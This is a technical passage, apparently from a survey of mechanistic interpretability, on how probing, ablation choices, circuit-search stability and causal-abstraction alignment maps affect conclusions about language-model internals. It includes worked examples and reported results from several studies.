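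Jiang's objection still applies to this design. Usama and Chang say they deleted the full correctness subspace, but they took it from the probe's own weights, and a probe for a yes-or-no property normally has just one direction. They don't report training a new probe on the altered activations, so the information may have survived. They also don't report deleting random directions for comparison, so it isn't clear whether 5.5% is more than any deletion of that size would cause. Removing single attention heads changed up to 63.3% of answers, but Usama and Chang acknowledge that this reflects the heads' general importance, not whether the heads carry information about correctness.

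Their outcome measure has a separate problem. Suppose a model did represent how likely it was to be right. That representation might affect how confident the model sounds or whether it checks its work, and neither would change the answer to a problem it had solved. Even deleting the representation completely could then leave the answers unchanged.

A low rate of changed answers can be misleading, because a researcher who deletes only the features closest to a probe's direction can miss most of the effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B and split the model's activations into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how strongly the model's "True" or "False" answer responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features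 appeared on both lists. Deleting 16 features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, close to Usama and Chang's figure. Deleting 16 that ranked high on both lists changed 13%, and deleting 54 of them changed 27%. Deleting random features changed 1%.

### When a probe and a deletion conflict

A probe shows what can be read linearly from a layer, while deleting a direction shows what the rest of the network responds to, so the two results can differ without conflicting. When Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M on Dyck, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last of the 24 layers, at 99.0%, yet deleting its direction there removed only 0.7% of the model's above-chance accuracy. The same kind of deletion four layers earlier removed 46%.

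Some apparent conflicts between probing and deletion arise because the two experiments use different activations. A Mamba layer returns its new contribution separately from the running total, so a researcher can easily probe one and delete from the other. Jiang had previously concluded that pretrained Mamba had no easily disrupted layer, but later traced that mistaken conclusion to such a mismatch.

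If a new probe can still read a property after a deletion, the claim that the deletion removed the property is false. In the parity networks, the ordinary run and the run with one direction deleted gave almost the same answers, and probes were about equally accurate on both. These measurements don't support the claim that parity was present in the first run and absent in the second. The activations do differ, but the difference shows only that one component is gone.

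If new probes fail and the network still performs normally, the right explanation depends on the task. Elazar and colleagues could read where phrases begin and end from BERT's last layer with 85% and 83% accuracy. After they removed this information, BERT's word predictions improved very slightly. BERT can predict words without marking phrase boundaries at that point, so it is reasonable to conclude that its final prediction step doesn't use them. One of Jiang's Mamba networks showed the same pattern on parity. After INLP removed 23 directions from its last layer, a new probe scored 51.4%, but the network lost no accuracy. This network still output the correct parity, so the altered activations must have contained it in a form that the linear probe couldn't read. The nonlinear rescaling step before the output head may have made the parity readable again.

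## One circuit measured with several kinds of ablation

Deleting a direction sets part of an activation to zero, but researchers who remove a whole head or connection must choose what later layers receive in its place. The most studied circuit in any language model scores very differently depending on that choice and a few similar ones.

### A circuit with a score of 87%

The circuit performs indirect object identification, the task described earlier in which GPT-2 should complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small does this with 26 attention heads in seven groups.

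To test the circuit, they ran the model on such prompts and replaced the heads outside the circuit with average activations. The averages came from prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name is repeated there, so nothing marks one as the right answer. They then compared how strongly the circuit and the full model preferred the right name:

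faithfulness = 100% × (circuit's lead for the right name) ÷ (full model's lead)

The lead is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's lead. A result above 100% would mean that the circuit's lead is larger than the full model's, and a negative result would mean that the circuit scores the wrong name higher than the right one.

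Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested this same circuit in different ways. They listed six choices that researchers make in such experiments and found that no two of seven earlier studies had made all six the same way.

| Choice | Options | In the 87% test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | layers, heads, neurons or features | heads |
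| What to cut | a part's whole output, one connection, or a whole path | whole outputs |
| Replacement value | zero, noise, an average, or another prompt's value | an average |
| Word positions | all, or only those the circuit specifies | specified ones |
| Direction | damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | damage |
| Where to intervene | in the circuit, or in everything else | everything else |

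The last two choices together produce the four scores used earlier to compare XOR subcircuits.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. This leaves every connection between the circuit's heads working, including those that aren't in the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead cut all the connections outside the circuit, faithfulness rose substantially. At the word positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%. They found the result worrying because this test best matches the original hypothesis.

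Replacing activations with those from a single three-name prompt, instead of an average, gave lower scores, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every word position also lowered the scores. Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. They also rose as more prompts went into the average.

The score also depended on how the results were averaged. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues had used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Across individual prompts, the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points,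 and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's lead is close to zero.

Two other circuits were similarly sensitive to the choice of ablation. One predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, in a small model with four attention layers. Its score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues ablated not just the parts outside the circuit but also the circuit's own parts at positions it doesn't specify, which suggests that those parts also do important work elsewhere in the prompt. When they ablated connections, the circuit scored much higher if they replaced activations with averages than with activations from another prompt.

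The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy was far higher when ablation used average activations than when it used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Ablating the whole model with averages gave about 33%, the same as guessing. Ablating it with the other athlete's activations again gave 0%, because these supply a wrong answer instead of just removing the right one. The researchers who found this circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the result doesn't refute them.

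### Four replacements for one number

Let a(x) be a component's value on prompt x, and let M(x, v) be the model's output on x when v replaces that value. The main ablations are then:

- **Zero:** M(x, 0)
- **Mean:** M(x, m), where m is the average of a over a set of prompts
- **Resample:** M(x, a(x′)), where x′ is a prompt drawn at random from the set
- **Optimal:** M(x, v\*), where v\* is the constant that brings M(x, v) closest to the normal output, on average over the prompts

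Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the fourth. They usually find v\* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

Suppose a component's value is 1 on one prompt and 7 on another, and the rest of the network squares it. The normal outputs are then 1 and 49. The table shows the squared error between these outputs and those under each ablation.

| Ablation | Replacement | Output | Average squared error |
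|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1,201 |
| Mean | 4 | 16 | 657 |
| Resample | 1 or 7, at random | 1 or 49 | 1,152 |
| Optimal | 5 | 25 | 576 |

Resampling causes no error when it draws the same prompt, and otherwise causes an error of 48, or 2,304 when squared. The optimal constant is 5 because its square, 25, is halfway between 1 and 49. If the rest of the network were linear, the mean would be optimal for squared error.

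The choice of ablation can change which component looks more important. If removing another component gave an error of 1,000 under every ablation, that component would rank above this one with mean or optimal ablation and below it with zero or resample ablation.

Li and Janson say an ablation can do damage by deletion, which removes information about the prompt, or by spoofing, which supplies false information. Suppose a classifier depends entirely on one component to choose between two labels. If it only lost that component's information, it should give each label a probability of one half. If the component instead takes its value from a prompt with the other label, the classifier is certain of the wrong label. Optimal ablation replaces the component's value with the constant that does the least damage. That constant also carries no information about the particular prompt, so any loss beyond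 that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

By that reasoning, spoofing causes most of the damage that researchers usually measure. Li and Janson ablated GPT-2's heads and feed-forward layers one at a time on the name task. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 33.0% as much loss as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation.

The choice of ablation also affects whether the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand looks good for its size. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the handmade one, but with each of the other ablations Li and Janson tried, a search could find a smaller circuit with 84–85% lower loss. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, since the handmade circuit came from a careful study of how the model does the task.

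But an optimal constant is chosen because it helps the model, and it may be a value the component never takes. In the example, −5 works as well as 5, although the component is never negative. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may elicit mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many spare mechanisms for a complex task because redundancy wastes capacity. This argument is weaker for GPT-2's name task, where Wang and colleagues found backup heads.

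### Choosing a name, or choosing which name

The component in the example has a constant part, 4, and a part that varies between prompts, −3 or +3. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Resampling also keeps the constant but may insert the wrong value for the varying part.

Every prompt in the name task calls for a name, so a head may carry the information that a name comes next on all of them. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to find a circuit that includes the decision to produce a name, and mean ablation to find one that only chooses which name. The average must come from similar prompts to preserve the information that a name comes next, since an average over ordinary text would remove much of it. A component could belong to the first circuit but not the second without contradiction.

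Miller and colleagues show this with a small transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each letter. The positions are the same for every string, so replacing the connection's values with those from another string doesn't change the output. Replacing the values with zeros removes the position information and makes the output wrong.

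An earlier study counted this connection as part of the true circuit, which is correct for zero ablation. But the three automatic search methods it tested use or approximate resampling, and none fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the reference circuit and adjusted two of the methods to cut connections instead of whole components, all three recovered the revised circuit perfectly.

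The two answer keys describe the same mechanism. People using either key can agree that the head receives positions through this connection and needs them, but they disagree about whether supplying the positions is part of the task. The ablations are also distinguishable, and the difference in their results concerns exactly the information that one circuit includes and the other omits.

### When a different question is no excuse

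If every ablation answered a different question, no circuit could fail a test, because its defenders could always say that the test answered some other question. But in the letter-counting example, we can state the two questions before running anything: does the head need this connection at all, and does the connection carry anything that varies between strings? From these questions we can predict which ablation will do damage, and their answers fit into a single account of the network.

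Some of the other differences Miller and colleagues found don't meet that standard. Calculating 80% or 125% from the same two prompts involves no new experiment, so it can't justify a different mechanism. Averaging over more prompts can't justify one either, because it only gives a better estimate of the same quantity.

The way a circuit is specified sometimes determines how it should be tested. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should test a circuit specified as connections by cutting connections, and test a circuit specified at particular word positions at those positions. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit in both ways, so the matching test cuts connections at particular positions. A score well above 100% on that test is evidence that the circuit omits something that normally weakens the model's preference. The circuit's 87% score on another test doesn't rebut this evidence,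 because that test left connections outside the circuit working.

In their study of copying circuits in Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the connections in a circuit with keeping every outgoing connection from the components where those connections start. Keeping the extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A high score with them included might support a claim about which components matter, but not a claim that the selected connections are enough.

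The difference between mean ablation and resampling is harder to judge. Both keep what is constant across the prompts, so the distinction between producing a name and choosing one doesn't explain why their results differ. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives an extreme example of this difference. In its circuits, each excluded connection takes its value from a corrupted version of the same prompt. With averages instead, one circuit for the Python task in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

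Replacing activations with those from a corrupted prompt may answer a different question from replacing them with averages. A corrupted prompt usually shares most of its words with the original, so its activations keep information about that particular prompt, which an average over many prompts loses. A circuit might therefore carry everything that distinguishes the two paired prompts, but not everything needed to answer one of them without the shared information. Alternatively, the averages might put the network in a state in which it cannot work properly, in which case the zero is weak evidence about the circuit. Researchers could help to separate these possibilities by replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from unrelated prompts, which are real activations but lack the shared information. Mixing them with the circuit's own activations could still disrupt the network,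 so a failure would be less informative than a success.

*Circuit Condensation* reasonably limits its claim to one kind of ablation and compares circuit sizes only under that kind. The narrower claim, "these connections are enough when everything else comes from the paired prompt," can be true even if "these connections are enough to do the task" is false.

### The same question with different data

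Circuits can also change when the question stays the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied this in edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps between the clean and corrupted runs, so it handles nonlinear networks better than standard edge attribution patching.

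They worked with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the name task, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. For each combination, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit with each, keeping the model, task and settings the same. On average, two of the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.561. Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped by 0.790, and those from paraphrased prompts by 0.799.

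Part of the variation comes from the network. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of GPT-2's connections exactly, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. The faster gradient estimates varied more, often by more than their average. A search keeps or drops each connection based on these estimates, so a small change in them can move a connection in or out of the circuit.

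They also changed the settings. The table shows four searches on the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The "inputs" version of EAP-IG takes its steps between the two prompts' inputs, and the "activations" version takes them between the prompts' internal activations. The numbers of shared connections follow from the reported sizes and overlaps.

| Version | Effects combined by | Replacement | Connections | Shared with the first circuit | Answers unlike the full model's |
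|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | sum | average | 28 | 28 | 19% |
| Inputs | sum | corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| Activations | sum | corrupted prompt | 17 | 4 | 20% |
| Inputs | median | corrupted prompt | 10 | 3 | 20% |

The first two searches differ only in the replacement value, a change that might alter the question. The second circuit lies entirely inside the first. Their overlap is 0.571, about the same as the average when only the data changed, so it gives little reason to think the two ablations identified different mechanisms.

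The second and third searches approximate the same effects, with the same replacement and the same way of combining prompts. Yet their circuits can share at most four connections, because the second circuit is entirely inside the first, and the third shares only four connections with the first. A difference in what the searches estimate can't explain this small overlap. Either the approximations are poor, or many connections matter about equally and small errors determine which ones the search keeps.

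Using a median instead of a sum could change the question, since a sum can depend heavily on a few prompts with large effects, while a median describes the typical prompt. But both summarise the same effects on individual prompts, so a difference between them doesn't show that the model used a different mechanism.

On the name task, the circuits in the same Llama model had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits explain so little, their disagreement with each other isn't strong evidence of several good explanations. EAP-IG had a similar problem on the copying task used by Bayat Makou and colleagues. In models with more than 160 million parameters, its circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG ranks connections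 separately, so the ones it keeps may not connect to each other.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG with relevance patching, another fast way to estimate the effects of patching. In this comparison, changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

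Méloux and colleagues do treat one of their variations, the strength of the noise, as a change of question. Some experiments corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the input, and the researcher chooses how much. That choice determines whether the experiment tests how components respond to small disturbances or large ones. In GPT-2, the overlap between circuits varied most at an intermediate strength of about 0.2. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search at several strengths to see whether it still finds the same circuit.

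They also caution that unstable results don't prove that a network has several equally good explanations, since more data or better estimates might remove some of the instability. An XOR network, by contrast, has several even when researchers test every input. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Before attributing a difference between circuits to the ablation, researchers should therefore measure how much the circuits differ when the ablation stays the same.

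### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on one kind of ablation since 2024, but some now fix the comparison in advance. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, pairs every prompt with fixed alternatives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues agree with Miller and colleagues that the alternative largely defines the task. For example, if the alternative prompt has a random name in place of one of the original names, the test measures whether the model ranks the right name above a random one, which is different from producing the right name.

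They define faithfulness as

(circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

A circuit that does no better than a fully ablated model then scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. They calculate this score at ten circuit sizes and report two summaries. One rewards higher scores, even above 1. The other penalises any departure from 1, so a circuit that scores 1.5 does well on the first summary and badly on the second.

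The benchmark tests every circuit by ablating with activations from the paired prompts. This favours searches that use the same ablation, as Mueller and colleagues expected. On GPT-2's name task, circuits found by edge attribution patching had an average distance from the full model of 0.03 when the search also used paired prompts, 0.28 when it used averages and 0.29 when it used optimal constants. For random circuits, the distance was 0.75.

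They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the name task, to check directly whether a search ranked the right connections highest. Searches using averages scored 0.78, those using optimal constants 0.77 and those using paired prompts 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These differences are small and come from one model, but paired prompts lost their large advantage when the researchers scored the connections themselves instead of the circuit's behaviour under that ablation.

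Other recent work still ablates by replacing activations with their averages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this to everything outside a circuit to test whether the circuit alone can produce the behaviour, then ablates the circuit to check that little of the behaviour remains. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that activation patching made good scores much easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits, and that averages gave more complete ones. Its circuits still did poorly on causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations that should leave the output unchanged if the proposed explanation is right.

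Some studies check whether a conclusion depends on the kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used zero ablation, and its conclusions held when the researchers repeated the experiments with averages. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares four replacements in a search for GPT-2's backup heads on the name task: zero, an average, another activation, and random noise with a matching average and spread. A score of 1 means that a ranking always places the backup heads above the others. Ablating one head at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement. Ranking heads by their effect when other heads were also ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974. The second method did better because it tested backup heads under the conditions in which they work, and the choice of replacement then made little difference.

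## Random networks that appear to run a chosen algorithm

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a task, but not what those parts compute. Researchers can test a hypothesis about what they compute by writing it as an algorithm, changing one of the algorithm's variables, making the matching change inside the network and comparing the results. If the results match for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes this idea as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and treats patching, ablation and circuit analysis as special cases of it.

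The test needs a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If researchers may use any translation they like, even a network with random weights can pass.

### One swap, step by step

The usual example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B1 (whether the first pair matches) and B2 (whether the second pair matches), and answers "yes" if they agree.

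*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network for this task. In a simplified version, each of the four items is 0 or 1. One hidden neuron computes p = |x1 − x2|, another computes q = |x3 − x4|, and the output is |p − q|, where 0 means "yes". Under the proposed translation, p = 0 means B1 is "yes" and q = 0 means B2 is "yes".

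To test it, we run the network on a base input and a source input, then copy p from the source run into the base run. In the algorithm, we copy B1.

| Run | B1 | B2 | Algorithm | p | q | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 0, 0 and 0, 1 | yes | no | no | 0 | 1 | 1, no |
| Source: 1, 0 and 1, 1 | no | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1, no |
| Base with B1 and p copied | no | no | yes | 1 | 1 | 0, yes |

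The two ordinary runs give "no", but the swap gives "yes" in both the algorithm and the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy, the score used earlier for the XOR network, is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the base and the source are always the same input, this score is ordinary accuracy.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger network by hand for items of three shapes, which allow 81 inputs. The network matched the algorithm on all 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs for a swap of one variable, and on all 531,441 combinations for a swap of both variables from separate sources.

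Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own group of neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which represent the algorithm's variable. The map must be reversible because researchers swap those coordinates and then convert the result back into activations. An identity map leaves the neurons as they are, a linear map usually rotates the activations, and a non-linear map can bend and rearrange them in more complicated ways. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, an earlier study could not match B1 and B2 to groups of neurons, but a rotation learned with distributed alignment search revealed them.

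Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues worry that allowing only linear maps would rule out real structure. They would rather allow any reversible map and find out by experiment which are useful.

### Every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The theorem covers swaps in which the copied values come from runs on actual inputs, which is the kind researchers normally use. It has five assumptions:

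- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
- Different inputs never produce the same hidden state, meaning the full list of activations at a layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

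The assumption about hidden states is less demanding than it looks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with exact real arithmetic, a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability 1.

A tiny network is enough to show how the trick works. It takes two bits, x and y, and has the hidden state (0.9x + 0.2y, −0.3x + 0.5y). It answers "yes" if these two numbers add up to more than 1. Suppose we drew the weights at random and the network happens to answer "yes" only when both bits are 1. Two algorithms give the same answers:

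- **Algorithm A** sets V to x, and answers "yes" if V and y are both 1.
- **Algorithm B** sets V to 1 if x and y are equal and to 0 otherwise, and answers "yes" if V and x are both 1.

They can give different outputs after a swap. If we copy V from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), V becomes 1 in both algorithms. A then outputs "yes" because y is 1, while B outputs "no" because x is 0.

The four inputs produce four distinct hidden states, so a map can label each state with its input and the value of V. Changing V creates a label that none of these four states has, such as "input (0, 1), V = 1". We have to assign some hidden state to that label, and we can pick an unused one that makes the network give the answer we want.

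| x, y | Hidden state | Answer | V in A | State after changing V in A | V in B | State after changing V in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | no | 0 | (−1, 0), no | 1 | (−1, 0), no |
| 0, 1 | (0.2, 0.5) | no | 0 | (2, 0), yes | 0 | (−2, 0), no |
| 1, 0 | (0.9, −0.3) | no | 1 | (−2, 0), no | 0 | (2, 0), yes |
| 1, 1 | (1.1, 0.2) | yes | 1 | (−3, 0), no | 1 | (−3, 0), no |

The network matches A with one map and B with the other on all 16 combinations of base and source. When the base and source have the same V, the swap changes nothing, so the network matches only because its ordinary answer is right. This is why the theorem assumes that the network solves the task.

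"Set V to 1 on the input (0, 1)" writes (2, 0) into the network under A's map and (−2, 0) under B's. These are two different experiments with the same description, so this is not a case of one procedure with two mechanisms. Neither state occurs in an ordinary run, and we chose both for the answers they produce. The perfect scores therefore reflect our choices and provide very little evidence about how the network works.

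If the map had to be linear, it could still fit A, because x changes the hidden state in a fixed direction, but it could not fit B. On the base input (1, 0), B's answer after a swap depends on whether the source bits are equal, and no linear coordinate of these hidden states can separate equal bits from unequal ones.

The general proof applies the same trick layer by layer. It gives every ordinary hidden state new coordinates, each unique to that state, so any one of them identifies the state and the values of the algorithm's variables. A swap mixes coordinates from different runs, and the map sends each new mixture to a hidden state with the output that the algorithm predicts. A small enough change to a suitable state leaves the output the same, so each suitable state is surrounded by a continuous region of others. The mixtures can be listed one by one, so there are always enough hidden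 states for them.

Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. Building it requires complete information about the hidden states and how the rest of the network responds to them.

### Language models with random weights

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps from examples. For the non-linear maps, they trained reversible neural networks of various sizes on some swaps and tested them on others.

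The first experiments used small networks that solved hierarchical equality more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, accuracy for B1 and B2 was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the network no longer keeps those variables there in a usable form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy in networks with random weights.

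One algorithm's accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first item into its variable and does the rest in one step. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists if the network meets the assumptions, so the researchers looked for why the maps failed. They found no two inputs with the same hidden state among 1.28 million. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but when they trained it on 1.28 million, it didn't get above 55% even on those training examples. The map was probably too small to memorise what it needed.

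The next experiments used the name task from the earlier sections, with Pythia language models of between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". It uses this variable to pick the remaining name. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size on essentially 100% of swaps. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The two smallest models never learned the task.

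These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. Here the map must have supplied that ability. Each swap replaced half of the coordinates at a layer, and the map turned the mixture back into activations. Training could therefore make the map produce whatever activations led the later layers to output the right name.

The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But it was sometimes higher than the model's performance, so linear maps may also have supplied some of the ability.

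In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random model, even with a complex, non-linear map. They could still match it to the trained model, perfectly with the non-linear map and reasonably well with the linear one. The random model's earlier score had apparently depended on the map memorising how the model encoded particular names.

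Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where a, b and c are each the result of comparing two items. One algorithm computes the two "and" results first. The other computes b and "a or c", then checks that both are true. The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's variables there. At that layer, linear maps gave perfect scores for the algorithm each network had learned, and about 75% and 65% for the wrong one. Non-linear maps almost eliminated this difference, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm the researchers had trained into each network.

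### Which maps should count?

A high interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network and an algorithm share a mechanism, unless the researcher limits the map and can justify the limit. Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes, and they compare the problem to the older, also unsettled debate about how complex a probe should be.

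Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to Hilary Putnam and John Searle's argument that almost any object performs almost any computation if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the mapping to respect cause and effect. The theorem implies that this requirement isn't enough, because the contrived maps meet it too.

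Geiger, Harding and Icard still accept a broad definition on which the network does implement the algorithm, since the map gives complete control over the output. But they do not think every implementation is a good explanation. They describe a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes D1, whether the first pair matches, and D2, the final answer, which it works out from all four items in one step. The circuit has no separate variable for whether the second pair matches. Yet D1 and D2 agree exactly when the second pair matches, so if we define B2 as "D1 and D2 agree", the circuit counts as an implementation of the original algorithm. However, changing B1 alone then requires changing both D1 and how the circuit computes D2.

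They judge this explanation by what it helps us predict. Researchers usually want to know how a system will behave on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training. If a child who compares shapes and faces has a general way of checking whether the second pair matches, the child should also succeed with a pair of arrows. A contrived definition of B2 gives no reason to expect that. The test with new names is based on the same standard, and it separated the trained language model from the random one.

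Allowing only linear maps is partly justified, because later parts of a network can easily read a variable that is stored linearly, and it is reasonable to guess that they use it in that form. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols non-linearly, but in 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stored that way. They expect the right limit on the maps to vary with the system and the task.

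*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists other safeguards. Researchers can assign each low-level part to only one variable, penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and change several variables at once to look for interactions. These safeguards make contrived maps harder to construct but don't rule them out.

### Linear maps can invent a variable too

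In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that limiting the map to linear functions doesn't solve the problem. In their thought experiment, a language model correctly chooses "is" after "key" and "are" after "keys". Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but connects its output to nothing, so the model's behaviour stays the same. A linear map can still make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

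Let g be the gender neuron, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let n be the activation along the direction that controls the verb. Both subjects are singular, so suppose n is the same for both. The map uses the coordinates g and n − kg, where k is any number, and assigns the algorithm's variable to g. Copying g from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence raises g by 2. The other coordinate stays the same, so n rises by 2k, and a large enough k makes the verb plural.

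The unused neuron and the direction that controls the output resemble the disconnected and dormant numbers in the patching example, but a general linear map can make the effect as large as we like. The model also uses the direction for n whenever a subject is plural, so that direction is not dormant, and the altered activation can look like one the model naturally produces on a different input. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that suitable linear maps exist under fairly broad conditions, and that rotations suffice under stricter ones.

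They then found such maps in real models. They allowed a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In Pythia-1B, the map made the subject's gender determine whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule nobody would expect a model of English to have learned.

The other example is a more plausible mistake. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so if a researcher copies the variable from the second sum into the first, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers couldn't match this variable to the model with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map produced the expected changes.

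The researchers then checked whether the model used what they had found with the map. They moved activations in the map's two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up. Deleting both coordinates for the carry left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs. Backup components might have hidden some of the damage, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't need the two carry coordinates.

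They also used the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10. This is the most informative result, because a real carry variable should be tied to the tens digit. It suggests the map created the link between the carry and the answer, although Llama may still have a real carry variable elsewhere.

### A valid abstraction with the wrong cause

An abstraction can be wrong even if the map uses single neurons and contains no tricks. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2. It copies x1 to a hidden neuron and then to the output, and ignores x2. We test it only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two inputs are always equal.

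The proposed algorithm copies its single input to a middle variable, and then to its output. We match the algorithm's input to x2, its middle variable to the hidden neuron and its output to the network's output. All the values agree on both inputs. The outputs still agree if we set the hidden neuron and the middle variable both to 0 or both to 1. The algorithm therefore meets the formal definition of a causal abstraction, but its output depends on x2, while the network's output is actually caused by x1. On the input (1, 0), the algorithm would output 0 and the network would output 1.

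One reply is that any explanation may fail on inputs that nobody considered. For any finite set of inputs, someone could build another network that behaves identically on all of them but differently on another input. Researchers should therefore state the inputs for which an explanation holds, and here they could add the condition "when x1 = x2". This is sensible because networks often learn shortcuts that work only on typical inputs, and researchers still want to explain those shortcuts.

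But the condition only makes the algorithm's predictions correct. The explanation is still wrong about the run on (1, 1), where the output is 1 because x1 is 1, and the failure on (1, 0) shows that mistake.

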